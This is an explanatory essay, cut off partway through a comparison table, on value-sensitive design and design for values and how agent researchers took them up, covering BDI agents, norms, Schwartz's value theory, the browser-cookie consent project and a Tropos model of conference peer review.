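# Value-Sensitive Design and Responsible Autonomy in Agent Research

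## Agents, norms, values and sociotechnical systems

Value-sensitive design is a method for taking human values such as privacy, health and fairness into account while designing a technology. Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed it in the study of human-computer interaction. A related school in the ethics of technology, centred on Delft in the Netherlands, calls its approach "design for values". Both began outside artificial intelligence and spread over some twenty years into research on autonomous agents, the branch of AI concerned with programs and robots that choose their own actions. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) calls value-sensitive design an ideal candidate for the design of AI. Explaining why agent researchers would want such a method requires a few terms from their field and a theory from psychology.

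### Agents and multiagent systems

An agent is a program or robot that pursues goals by choosing its own actions without step-by-step instruction. Researchers have never fully agreed on the details, as the computer scientists Jennings and Wooldridge acknowledge, but the two expect most of their colleagues to accept a short definition of an agent as a computer system, situated in some environment, that can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. By autonomy they mean only that the system acts without a person stepping in directly and controls its own actions and internal state.

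*Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) lists four properties of an agent. The assistant in *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017), which orders and serves meals for an elderly person at home, needs all four. It works without supervision (autonomy) and exchanges messages with its user and the restaurant's ordering system (social ability). It starts arranging lunch without waiting for a command (pro-activeness), and if the restaurant is closed, it responds in time to arrange lunch another way (reactivity).

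"Agent" can also refer to how a program appears on the screen, which causes some confusion. In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, Erickson separated this appearance from what the program can do. His example is a program that intercepts messages and schedules meetings. One designer might present it as an electronic secretary with a face, and another as a plain calendar that shows outsiders the free slots, but both versions could follow the same rules. Agent researchers mostly use the word to mean the underlying program.

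A multiagent system is a system in which several agents, artificial or human, interact. The meal assistant, its user and the restaurant's ordering program form a small one.

### BDI agents and the choice between plans

One long-established way to build an agent is called BDI, for belief, desire and intention. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) use these psychological terms for components of a program's state. Beliefs are the program's information about its surroundings. They may be wrong, and can be stored in an ordinary database. Desires are its objectives, which later researchers usually call goals, and they need not be compatible. For example, an air-traffic system may be instructed to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and maximise runway throughput, even when it cannot do all three. Intentions are the courses of action to which the agent is currently committed.

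Intentions let an agent keep to its chosen course and reconsider only when something significant has happened. This is a compromise between classical decision theory, which would make the agent recompute its best action whenever the world changed, and a conventional program, which runs to the end regardless once started. Constant recomputing is a problem because the world may well change again during the computation. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, with up to seventy or eighty agents running at once. The agent that set the landing order kept to its schedule until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could make its slot, so a change in the wind alone did not trigger a new calculation.

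A practical BDI agent does not invent its courses of action either. Programmers write them in advance, as a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger (the event that calls it up), a precondition (what must be true for the plan to be usable) and a body, which consists of actions and smaller goals. The agent then runs in a loop:

1. It reads the events that have come in and lists the options they open up.
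2. It selects some of these options and adds them to its intentions.
3. It carries out the next action, if one is due.
4. It takes in new events, and drops the goals that it has reached or can no longer reach.

The second step is the one that matters for values. Suppose the goal is that the user eats. The meal assistant's library has three ways to provide food: toast, a frozen meal, or pizza, which can come from a local firm or a cheaper multinational. All of them reach the goal, so if the preconditions hold for more than one, the beliefs and the goal don't determine which to pick.

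According to Cranefield and colleagues, this choice is often left to the programmer, who may make it simply by the order in which the plans are listed in a file. Otherwise the agent applies a built-in criterion, usually utility, resources or time. In OASIS, the programmers narrowed the choice before the system ran. An aircraft can meet an arrival time in many ways, for instance by flying low at full speed, but the aircraft agents had plans for only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. Saving fuel is sensible, but without other plans these agents could not trade it against anything else, such as noise on the ground.

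This usually works well in a system with one kind of task. Cranefield and colleagues point out that it fails for a companion robot or a health coach, whose tasks are largely unrelated and may need different criteria.

### Norms

A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do in a given context. "Do not serve this user anything with nuts in it" and "pay for what you order" are both norms. Agent researchers use the word for both social customs and laws, as *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) makes explicit.

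Logicians in the field distinguish regulative norms from constitutive norms. Regulative norms are the obligations, prohibitions and permissions that apply to an agent, and a permission can be an exception to a prohibition. Constitutive norms define the concepts that a system of rules needs, such as "safety". *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) formally defines a normative system as a triple $\langle C, R, > \rangle$, where $C$ is a set of constitutive norms, $R$ a set of regulative norms, and $>$ a priority relation that resolves conflicts between norms.

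A constraint is a norm only if agents can break it. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, give the example of a bank. The bank's software can prevent an account from being overdrawn, which is called regimentation. It cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more money than he has, so the bank can only make a rule against this and act on breaches, which is called regulation. Designers of multiagent systems therefore have a choice. Regimentation prevents violations but reduces the agents' autonomy, as *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) notes, while sanctions leave agents free to violate a norm and penalise them afterwards.

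A software agent ordinarily represents a person or an organisation, its "principal", and the rules apply to the principal. Noriega and colleagues compare the agent to an accountant who prepares a business's tax filing. If the filing breaks a norm, the business owner generally bears the consequences.

### Values and preferences

Norms often permit several options without ranking them, as when a traveller may lawfully go by either train or plane. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) therefore uses norms to define what is permitted or prohibited, and value systems to define what is preferred.

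A value is a general, lasting judgement that something is good or important, such as privacy, health or fairness. Cranefield and colleagues identify two properties that make values useful to a programmer. Values are generic, so one value can bear on otherwise unrelated decisions. Eating well, exercising and avoiding stress, for example, all contribute to health. Values also allow comparison, as when a salad is judged healthier than a pizza. However, values are hard to measure directly. The money a person owns only approximates their wealth, which may include other assets.

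Preferences are narrower than values. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of agents that use large language models to operate websites, treats preferences as task-specific constraints that correspond directly to something on the page, such as choosing the vegan option or self-service. Values are goals that hold across tasks, and they have no such direct counterpart on the page, so somebody has to interpret them first. For example, concern for the welfare of all people and of nature might lead a shopper to a local business, an eco-friendly product, or a longer-lasting one.

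Confusingly, agent researchers also use the term "value preference" to mean a ranking of one value above another. Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, describe Charlie, who is visually impaired. When he travels alone, he ranks safety above privacy, so his agent takes pictures of his surroundings and shares them with his friends. When he travels with Dave, a friend he trusts, he doesn't need to give up privacy. Charlie cares about both values throughout, and only their order depends on the context.

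### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Agent researchers have mostly taken their list of values, and their account of how those values relate, from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Values are more abstract than norms, which usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements of human existence: the needs of individuals as organisms, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups.

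| Value | What it aims at | Side of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared by openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
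| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from what would upset others or break expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

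Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives. Achievement sits beside power, for example, because someone who seeks personal success will often strengthen their social position by the same acts. Values on opposite sides conflict because acts that serve one tend to obstruct the other. Achievement is opposed to benevolence because pursuing one's own success can get in the way of helping others. The circle reduces to two oppositions, self-enhancement against self-transcendence and openness to change against conservation. People still hold opposed values, and Schwartz (2022) observes that they pursue them through different acts, at different times and in different settings.

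Schwartz reports support for the circle in samples from 67 nations. People differ substantially in how important they find each value, but the same oppositions between values recur. He concedes that no test could settle whether ten values are enough, but when researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought the survey might have missed, they found no eleventh basic value.

The circle also implies that if an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlation with the others should fall steadily in both directions around it. In a European survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people rated how much they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. As Schwartz expected, agreement correlated negatively with conformity and tradition, and positively with universalism and hedonism.

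This appeals to people who program agents because it offers a short list of values, a map of their conflicts, and individual differences that come down to priorities. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes a similar picture. It describes a society by one shared "grounding", which fixes what the values mean, a set of $L$ value systems that rank them differently, and a function that assigns each agent to one of the $L$. The paper grants that people could also differ over what the values mean, but assumes a near-consensus, partly because two agents' value systems couldn't be compared without one. The need for a consensus is hardly evidence that one exists. Schwartz's surveys don't provide that evidence either, since two people can both rank universalism first and still disagree about whether the local pizza or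 the frozen meal serves it better.

Cranefield and colleagues assume that values are relatively stable over a lifetime, whereas Schwartz expects priorities to shift with age and circumstance. He expects older people, for instance, to give more weight to security and tradition and less to stimulation, so an assistant for the elderly could not simply keep the settings its user would have chosen at thirty. Dignum cites Schwartz for the consistency of "moral values" across cultures, but "moral" is her description, and his list includes power and hedonism. His theory describes what motivates people and leaves open which of their values a machine ought to serve.

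### The question for agent research

A sociotechnical system consists of people, institutions and technical components considered as one system. Some agent researchers use the term more strictly to mean autonomous people and organisations that interact through technical components, as in *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012).

Agent research used plans and commitments to make agents effective, and norms and sanctions to make them follow rules. It had given less thought to the people affected by agents. Erickson complained that researchers were busy making agents smarter and more lifelike while relatively few asked how people might experience them. Value-sensitive design and design for values, the two traditions outside the field, began by asking whose values a technology serves. Their main points of contact with agent research fall in 1997, 2010, 2013 and 2017. The questions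 are what agent researchers took from these traditions, and what happened to the borrowed method once the design covered the people, rules and machines around an agent as well as the agent itself.

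## Value-sensitive design and design for values

Batya Friedman began developing value-sensitive design in the 1990s. In 1997 she edited *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, a book on agency, privacy and bias in computer systems. That year she also wrote with Helen Nissenbaum about software agents and the autonomy of their users. She was already calling on her colleagues to "embrace value-sensitive design as part of the culture of computer science", as Simon, Wong and Rieder note in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020). In 1999 Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they founded a laboratory for the method.

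Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), trace concern about human values in computing to the 1950s, when Norbert Wiener argued that technology could help create a more just society only if people took control of it. By the 2000s, researchers in several fields were working on particular values. Those in computer-supported cooperative work wanted to help people collaborate, and those in participatory design wanted to bring democracy into the design process. Friedman's group wanted a single method that covered all values, especially moral ones, and that designers could apply from the start of a project, both in and outside the workplace.

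They also wanted to distinguish ethics from usability. One of their examples, borrowed from Jakob Nielsen, is a system that looks for fraud in unemployment benefit claims by asking applicants many personal questions and checking the answers for inconsistencies. Applicants might find the system very easy to use and still object that it invades their privacy.

### Why a design is never neutral

The method rests on the claim that any technology makes some activities easier and others harder, and so favours some values over others, whether or not its designers thought about them. An online calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail supports accountability within an organisation but makes privacy difficult. The fuel-saving plans in the air-traffic system OASIS similarly favour some values over others.

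Friedman and colleagues think that a technology's features make some uses easier, but that its actual use depends on what people are trying to do. They call this position interactional, and contrast it with the views that designers inscribe values into a technology and that a technology merely transmits social forces. On their view, the calendar's features do not settle what happens in the office. Similarly, a screwdriver is made for turning screws and works poorly as a ladle, but people also use it to pry things open and dig up weeds. Use then leads to redesign, as when a software company updates a product in response to what customers did with the previous version.

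Albrechtslund objected in 2007 that use, rather than design, determines which values a technology realises. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) grants that this is partly true, but replies that design still determines which actions are open to users. Friedman's group had already said something similar. The objection still applies to anyone who expects a well-designed product to guarantee a good outcome.

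### The three investigations

Designers who follow value-sensitive design carry out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, repeating them and revising each in light of the others. They can begin with a value, a technology or a context of use, whichever is most central to their work.

In a conceptual investigation, which is mostly thinking and reading, designers ask whom the technology will affect, which values are at stake, and how to trade one value against another. They also define those values, and a definition can change the whole project. In research on trust between people online, Friedman and her colleagues took trust to be a person's belief that somebody with the power to hurt her will choose not to. The report *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999) had instead used the word for computer systems that are correct, secure and reliable. A team that starts from the report's definition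 will test software, while one that starts from Friedman's has to study what people can find out about each other's intentions.

In an empirical investigation, researchers study the people who use the technology or are affected by it. They can use any social science method, including interviews, surveys, observation, experiments and physiological measurements. They might ask how people rank competing values, or whether people's actions match what they say. For interviews, Friedman and colleagues recommend asking "Why?" more than once. Their example is an elderly person who dislikes a video monitoring system. When first asked why, she explains that she doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asking again reveals that she may have a new friend whom she considers none of their business. A designer who stopped at the first answer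 would see that her wishes conflict with her family's, but would miss what privacy means to her.

A technical investigation is about the technology itself and can take two forms. In the first, designers examine how the features of an existing system support or hinder a value. For example, some video systems for remote collaboration show a blurred view of each office, while others show clearly who is there and what they are doing, so they balance privacy and awareness of colleagues differently. In the second, designers build something new to support a value. Fuchs, for example, wrote a notification service in which a person's wish for privacy overrides other group members' wish to know what that person is doing.

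Technical investigations study the technology itself, while empirical investigations study the people who use it. The two can look alike because both involve observing a technology. For example, comparing the default settings of two browsers is a technical investigation, and watching people use the browsers is an empirical one.

### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Direct stakeholders are the people and organisations that interact with a system or its output. Indirect stakeholders are any others affected by its use. Designers tend to overlook indirect stakeholders, even when they are the more important group. Friedman and colleagues point to computerised medical records, which designers often built for doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers, with too little regard for patients' privacy.

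One person can be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder, because the distinction concerns a person's relation to the system. An urban planner who uses a simulation to evaluate a new road is a direct stakeholder, and if she lives near the road, she is also an indirect stakeholder. For a meal assistant like the one Cranefield and colleagues describe, the elderly user and the restaurant staff who receive its orders would be direct stakeholders, and a daughter who worries about her father's diet would be an indirect stakeholder.

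In some projects, almost everyone on earth could claim to be an indirect stakeholder. As a rule of thumb, Friedman and colleagues give priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. Representatives or advocates should speak for people who cannot easily speak for themselves, such as some children and elderly people.

A study of artificial windows shows what considering indirect stakeholders adds. Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues tested whether a large plasma screen showing a live view of a plaza could benefit office workers as much as a real window. They compared the screen with the actual view and with a covered window, measuring heart rate, eye movements and performance on cognitive and creative tasks. In preliminary results, people looked at the screen as often as at the real window, but the real window relieved low-level stress more when they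 gazed for thirty seconds or longer.

The study had so far considered only direct stakeholders, but the researchers then realised that people crossing the plaza were appearing on the screen without knowing it. They surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed another 30 in depth. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, whether the images would go to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and to one viewer or to millions. The team also asked the office workers some of the same questions. Men who had been on camera were more often concerned than men who had sat in front of the screen, while women's answers did not differ between the two groups. Studying only the office workers would have missed most of these findings.

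### Designer values, stakeholder values and supported values

The Washington laboratory's page *About VSD* distinguishes between the designers' values, the stakeholders' values, and the values that the technology explicitly supports. Designers' own values may differ from those they intend the product to support. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, want designers to be open about both, and to explain why they include some groups and leave out others.

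The distinction mattered most in UrbanSim, a program that predicts how a city region will develop over twenty years or more under different policies. Its stakeholders disagreed widely. Some wanted walkable neighbourhoods or open space, while others wanted room for business to expand, or minimal government intervention. Borning and his team committed the program to fairness (including freedom from bias), accountability and democracy. They decided that supporting democracy meant neither favouring nor ruling out any stakeholder's values in advance. Users could compare policies by what mattered to them, selecting from a large collection of indicators such as the acres of rural land lost each year.

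The team had ruled out privileging one mode of transport over another, so the simulation had to include walking, although leaving it out would have been easier. Answering questions about walking required a finer spatial scale than cars did. Even so, Friedman and colleagues caution that the program is not neutral towards democratic decisions and cannot ensure them on its own.

### Informed consent and browser cookies

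A project on cookies, the small files that websites store through a visitor's browser, best illustrates all three investigations. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of websites that collected identifying information neither told users nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll that year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues set out to build a browser that supported informed consent.

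They began with a conceptual investigation. Drawing on sources such as the Belmont Report, a set of American principles for protecting human research subjects, they divided informed consent into five criteria:

- **Disclosure:** the user receives accurate information about the benefits and harms to expect.
- **Comprehension:** the user interprets that information correctly.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody controls or coerces the user's action.
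- **Competence:** the user has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities needed to consent.
- **Agreement:** the user has a reasonably clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw at any time.

The team then conducted a technical investigation of existing software, using the five criteria to assess how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had handled cookies over five years, beginning in 1995. The browsers had improved by making cookies more visible and giving users more ways to accept or refuse them. But as of 1999 they still gave users no information about the likely harms and benefits of a particular cookie. Internet Explorer users had to decline third-party cookies one at a time. Neither browser alerted users when a site wanted to use a cookie, as opposed to storing one. By default, both browsers still accepted every cookie and disclosed nothing about it, as they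 had in 1995.

The team then modified Mozilla, the open-source code for Netscape Navigator, by adding a sidebar next to the web page. Each time a site set a cookie, a coloured entry appeared there, red for a third-party cookie and green for any other. Users could ignore the entries or click on one to open a tool for managing that cookie. The team also added information about individual cookies and cookies in general, which users could read when making a decision.

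For the empirical investigation, the team ran evaluations with users during this work, and the results changed its initial definition. Early versions supported informed consent but were less usable. If a browser keeps asking for consent to trivial things, users may pay less attention when something important comes up, and if the requests become a nuisance, users stop reading them and accept or decline automatically. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, which requires the browser to meet the other five without unduly diverting users from what they are doing.

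Friedman and colleagues call the project a proof of concept. They say the evaluations validated the redesign, but give no figures on how much better users understood cookies afterwards. The case does show that the investigations can correct one another. The literature on medical research had yielded five sensible criteria, but the need for a sixth became clear only when people tried to browse the web.

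### Design for values

The Delft school developed alongside the Washington group. Its main figures are the philosophers Jeroen van den Hoven and Ibo van de Poel, who edited the *Handbook of Ethics, Values, and Technological Design* with Pieter Vermaas in 2015. The handbook has chapters on single values, such as well-being, and on fields as different as fashion and water management. Delft also has a Design for Values Institute.

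Van de Poel uses "design for values" as an umbrella term that includes Friedman's method. Friedman and colleagues (2017) cite van den Hoven for four claims the two schools share: designers can embed values in technology, technologies have real and sometimes hidden effects on people, thinking explicitly about values in design matters morally, and designers should do so early. The schools differ mainly in background. Brey (2009) classes value-sensitive design as an approach within computer science rather than ethics. The Delft school came from moral philosophy, which shows first in what its members mean by a value.

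In 2006, Friedman's group defined a value as what a person or group considers important in life, which covered friendship, clean air and morning tea. By 2017 they had added "with a focus on ethics and morality". Van de Poel finds the newer definition good enough as a general description, but warns that what people consider important can differ from what is morally valuable. Some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, but this does not make discrimination a value to design for. He holds that values are what people have reason to value, so designers should examine the values that stakeholders express and stay open to moral values that nobody mentioned. He suggests that the people concerned deliberate about this together, rather than designers or their clients deciding alone.

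The second difference is that the Delft school treats values as requirements that a product must meet, much as it must meet a requirement on weight or cost. "Privacy" is too abstract for this, so designers have to say what they mean by it before they can derive norms and technical requirements, a step for which Van de Poel proposed the value hierarchy. He illustrates the problem with a health app and three conceptions of privacy:

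| Conception of privacy | What it means | What the app needs |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others do not know the information | Little data, stored anonymously if possible and deleted after some time |
| Control | People decide what they share, with whom and for what purpose | An interface for making and revising these decisions, and a database that records them |
| Contextual integrity | Data flows only where the norms of the setting allow, for example to a doctor but not to an employer | Norms agreed beforehand and built into the app |

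These are substantially different pieces of software, and the makers of each could truthfully say that they had designed for privacy.

Requirements also make conflicts between values visible. A lighter car uses less energy but has less room for safety features such as airbags. Van de Poel lists four ways to deal with such conflicts. Designers can put the values on a common scale and choose the design with the best total, as in cost-benefit analysis. They can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets all of them. They can reconsider what the values require in this case, since another adequate interpretation may remove the conflict. They can also invent a design that avoids the conflict.

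Conflicts can also arise between people, as when one group thinks sustainability matters more than safety and another disagrees. Designers can then include features that most stakeholders want and avoid those that some strongly oppose, a technique from Friedman's school called value dams and flows. Stakeholders can also negotiate, but Van de Poel points out that a compromise may reflect the wishes of the powerful and neglect marginalised groups or future generations. He is more hopeful about deliberation aimed at what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, where people agree on a set of requirements while still disagreeing somewhat about the values behind them.

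Designing for values continues after a product is in use. An appliance that saves energy is also cheaper to run, so people may use it more and cancel out the saving. Values can also change. Designers of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, had reason to think about the privacy of information, but people felt intruded upon even when the device was not recording. The designers then had to consider a different kind of privacy, that of the space around a person.

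### Universal values and unheard voices

Friedman's group makes the psychological claim that certain values are universal, which has drawn more criticism than any other part of the method. Inuit families in an igloo, for example, have no separate rooms but have conventions that give them some privacy. Friedman and colleagues add that a value looks more universal the more abstractly one describes it, while concrete descriptions show the differences between cultures.

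In 2012 Borning himself, with Michael Muller, proposed tempering the group's position on universal values and giving more context for the lists of values that designers consult. Other critics went further. *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design* (Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues, 2024) reports the view of JafariNaimi and colleagues that values are situated in people's experiences and practices, and recommends their idea of treating a value as a hypothesis to investigate. Martin and colleagues proposed designing for norms instead, to avoid Western biases in lists of values, but norms can reinforce a community's existing inequalities.

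The claim that values are universal matters less to design than the dispute over it suggests. Nobody can build a browser or a robot from the abstract idea of privacy on which all cultures agree. Designers have to choose particular features, and at that concrete level Friedman's group expects cultures to differ. Ready-made lists of values are a greater risk, because a busy team may treat them as complete. The group's 2006 list has thirteen entries, including human welfare and calmness, and the group warns that it is only an aid to thinking.

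Borning and Muller also wanted researchers to let participants speak more in publications and to be clearer about their own role as researchers. The later advice that designers should state their own values partly addresses this. Gammon and colleagues go further in their teaching version of the window study, which includes the research team in the table of stakeholders, with its own values, benefits and possible harms.

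They also find a gap in the original study. The researchers deliberately compared the watchers with the watched, but they asked only people on a university campus. That sample may overrepresent privileged people, and in the United States some racial and poorer communities live under much heavier surveillance. Even a careful list of everyone around a particular window could not include those communities. One remedy is to start with people designers usually leave out. Zolyomi and colleagues did this in a study of university teamwork, interviewing autistic students and disability staff rather than other students and lecturers. The values they found included social comfort and freedom from stigma, which a study of the majority might well have missed.

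### Moral values and mere preferences

Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that the method lacks a normative basis. If values are what people consider important, an empirical investigation produces facts about people, and Friedman's group itself insists that "is" does not imply "ought". In its 2006 account, the group leaves the question of whether moral values should outweigh non-moral ones to each project's conceptual investigation. It names duty-based ethics, consequentialism and virtue ethics as parts of morality without choosing among them.

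Van de Poel observes that this criticism seems to be the opposite of Borning and Muller's, since they find too much moral commitment in the method rather than too little. He concludes that designers work amid disagreement and moral uncertainty, so the method should not be tied to a single moral theory.

That is a good reason not to impose one theory, but it leaves designers without a way to tell a moral value from a strong preference. The Delft school needs one more than Friedman's group does, because its definition depends on the difference. Joint deliberation is a procedure for reaching a judgement, and its result depends on who takes part. An overlapping consensus helps when people can agree on the requirements anyway. When they cannot, somebody has to decide, and neither school says on what grounds. A 2021 article in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, listed among Delft Design for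 Values' *TU Delft publications*, criticises both schools for articulating "values" too vaguely.

### Technical fixes and use in practice

Another criticism is that designing for values encourages people to solve social problems with technology. Van de Poel sees nothing wrong with a technical solution that works, but worries that designers will work on the problems they can solve instead of the real ones. Friedman and colleagues (2017) partly answer this worry by including social structure in what a team may design. They argue that changing the technology and the social arrangements together can make solutions possible that neither change would allow alone. For example, a team worried about the office calendar could change who may ask whom about an appointment, as well as what the screen shows.

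Teams may lack the authority to do this. Gammon and colleagues point out that an engineer who knows the method may work with people who do not, in a company that sees time spent on values as a threat to profit. They suggest that students learn to find allies and argue for values inside an organisation.

The method has also been written about far more than it has been carried through. In October 2017 a Google Scholar search for "value sensitive design" returned over 3,500 works, yet in 2024 Van de Poel found few good examples of projects that dealt with several values from beginning to end and were then systematically evaluated. Most attention had gone to the early phases, such as eliciting values, and less to turning those values into technical choices. The cookie project remains useful partly because it got as far as changing software. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical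 ecosystems* reports that the literature describes the three investigations mainly by what practitioners should aim to achieve in them, which may help explain the difficulty.

The same gap exists in work on AI. Simon, Wong and Rieder applied value-sensitive design to algorithmic bias, and Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) listed intelligent algorithms among eight "grand challenges" for the method, along with power and evaluation. But *Values in Design Methodologies for AI* examined whether practitioners' methodologies had adopted the method and found that its application was limited, despite some recent steps towards closing the gap.

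Van de Poel adds that there are no good methods yet for checking whether a finished design embeds the values its makers intended. He therefore prefers the term "design for privacy" to "privacy by design", since no design will ever resolve every privacy problem.

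## Why a value is not a goal in agent-oriented software engineering

The weak point of value-sensitive design is turning values into technical choices. This task resembles the daily work of requirements engineers, who find out what people need from a system and write it down in a form that programmers can use. Yet the two fields had little contact. In *Accounting for Values in Design*, Detweiler (2016) counted 154 publications from 1996 to 2009 in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery that mentioned value-sensitive design. Of these, 78 came from human-computer interaction conferences and journals, while requirements and software engineers had paid little attention to human values.

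Detweiler, Hindriks and Jonker tried to connect value-sensitive design to the engineering of agent systems in *Principles for value-sensitive agent-oriented software engineering* (2011). They had presented the paper in May 2010 at a Toronto workshop of AAMAS, the international conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems. They asked whether an existing method for designing agent systems could represent the values that value-sensitive design identifies. They concluded that it could not do so properly, because it would have to represent values as goals, which they are not.

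### Agent researchers and ethicists at Delft

Like design for values, the paper came from Delft University of Technology, where Christian Detweiler worked in two departments, one for interactive intelligence and one for values, technology and innovation. He reprinted the paper as a chapter of his doctoral thesis, which the agent researcher Catholijn Jonker and the ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven supervised, with Koen Hindriks as co-supervisor. Ibo van de Poel sat on the examining committee. In 2011 Detweiler and van den Hoven also wrote with Alina Pommeranz and Helen Nissenbaum on "building bridges" between requirements engineering, human-computer interaction and ethics. Jonker and van den Hoven later worked together on a paper about estimating people's value preferences, which *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) cites.

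Friedman gave an invited talk to agent researchers at AAMAS in Saint Paul, Minnesota, in May 2013, and Jonker co-edited that year's proceedings. In *Agents of Value*, Friedman started from the fact that agents, human or technological, act on behalf of others. To do so effectively and ethically, they must meaningfully account for what those people consider important in life. In her abstract, she said she would discuss where tensions between values arise in a multiagent system, and she offered researchers three methods: analysing direct and indirect stakeholders, writing value scenarios, and using Envisioning Cards, a toolkit meant to stimulate designers' imagination. All three help a team notice values. Three years earlier, Detweiler and his colleagues had taken up the separate problem of how to write those values into an agent's specification.

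### Six principles for a design method

Detweiler and his colleagues use Facebook as their motivating case. In 2009 the company changed its website so that users could no longer choose who saw their list of friends, and it made their profile pictures and the pages they liked public. Users were outraged at the loss of privacy and of control over their information. Facebook replied that it was upholding openness, a value it believed its audience shared. The researchers describe Facebook as moving from the value of openness to a norm that everybody should share personal information. They suggest that autonomy, which both sides valued, could have supported a different norm, under which each person decides for herself what to share.

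Nobody had discussed this conflict openly before the change took effect, and the designers may simply have assumed that users thought as they did. Detweiler and his colleagues regard the risk as especially serious for agents, which act on people's behalf. They propose six principles for any design method:

1. Designers elicit the values of all stakeholders, and their own, as far as these are relevant to the system.
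2. They address stakeholders' values in every phase of the design.
3. They discuss conflicts between their own values and the stakeholders' with whoever ordered the system.
4. They state explicitly, throughout the design, what each relevant value amounts to in the case at hand. On Facebook, for example, autonomy amounts to control over who sees one's information.
5. They can justify and evaluate design decisions by these concrete forms of the stakeholders' values.
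6. They make conflicts between values clear and address them together with the stakeholders.

The principle about whoever ordered the system would have done little for Facebook's users, because the company that ordered the changes was the one that wanted openness. The users would have had to rely on the last principle, the only one that requires designers to settle anything with stakeholders.

### A conference management system in Tropos

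The team chose Tropos as the existing method to test against the principles. *Modeling the Multiple Sclerosis Brain Disease Using Agents* (2017) credits it to Castro and colleagues in 2002 and describes it as built on the notions of agent, goal, plan and resource, which developers use from the first requirements analysis to the detailed design. A Tropos model is a diagram of actors and their goals. If an actor cannot achieve a goal alone, the diagram shows which other actor it depends on.

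Tropos has two kinds of goal. A hard goal has a clear test of success, such as "the author receives the reviews". A soft-goal has no clear test, so an actor can only meet it well enough, which requirements engineers call "satisficing". Tropos could represent a value such as fairness only as a soft-goal. Detweiler and his colleagues had considered some alternatives from general software engineering and found them worse. "Non-functional requirements" include maintainability and portability, which are properties of software, very unlike justice or trust. "Soft constraints" are preferred but not required, so a designer who breaks one has done nothing wrong.

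The system they modelled manages peer review for an academic conference. It takes in submissions, lets reviewers bid for papers, distributes them, collects the reports and announces the results. Other researchers had already used this example to compare agent-oriented methods, with authors, reviewers, programme chairs and the publisher as stakeholders. Detweiler and his colleagues added two indirect stakeholders, the research community and the general public with its government. In semi-structured interviews, they then asked people what harms and benefits they expected and worked out with them which values lay behind the answers.

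Authors liked their own anonymity because it made reviewers judge the paper rather than the writer's academic rank, but they disliked the reviewers' anonymity because they could not tell how expert a reviewer was, and a reviewer could push a pet concern without being identified. The team identified fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability as the values underlying these answers. Reviewers wanted to stay anonymous so that they could be as critical as they felt necessary, which the team traced to privacy and the quality of publications. One programme chair worried that visible names would lead to bias by gender or ethnicity. Publishers cared about quality, profit and trust, researchers about scientific integrity, and the public about knowledge.

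In the model, the author has the goal of knowing who the reviewer is, which contributes to the soft-goals of transparency and accountability. The author depends on the programme chair for this, because only the chair can disclose the reviewer's identity. The reviewer depends on the chair to protect that identity, for the sake of privacy and scientific integrity. The chair therefore has two goals that no system can achieve together.

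Readers can see this clash in the diagram, but Tropos could not express the conflict of values behind it. It could show that one goal is part of another, is a means to another, or contributes to another, but it allowed only one such link between any two goals, so a modeller could not show transparency and privacy each hindering the other. Contributions came in four grades, from strongly positive to strongly negative, but a modeller could not record that one value outweighs another. A dependency between actors could have only one reason, so the team had to invent an intermediate goal to connect the reviewer's anonymity to the two values it served.

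Detweiler and his colleagues judged Tropos by the six principles twice, before and after describing the case, and the verdicts do not quite agree.

| What the principle asks for | Before the case study | After the case study |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting everyone's values, including the designers' | To some extent | To some extent |
| Addressing values in every phase | To some extent | Yes, if values count as goals |
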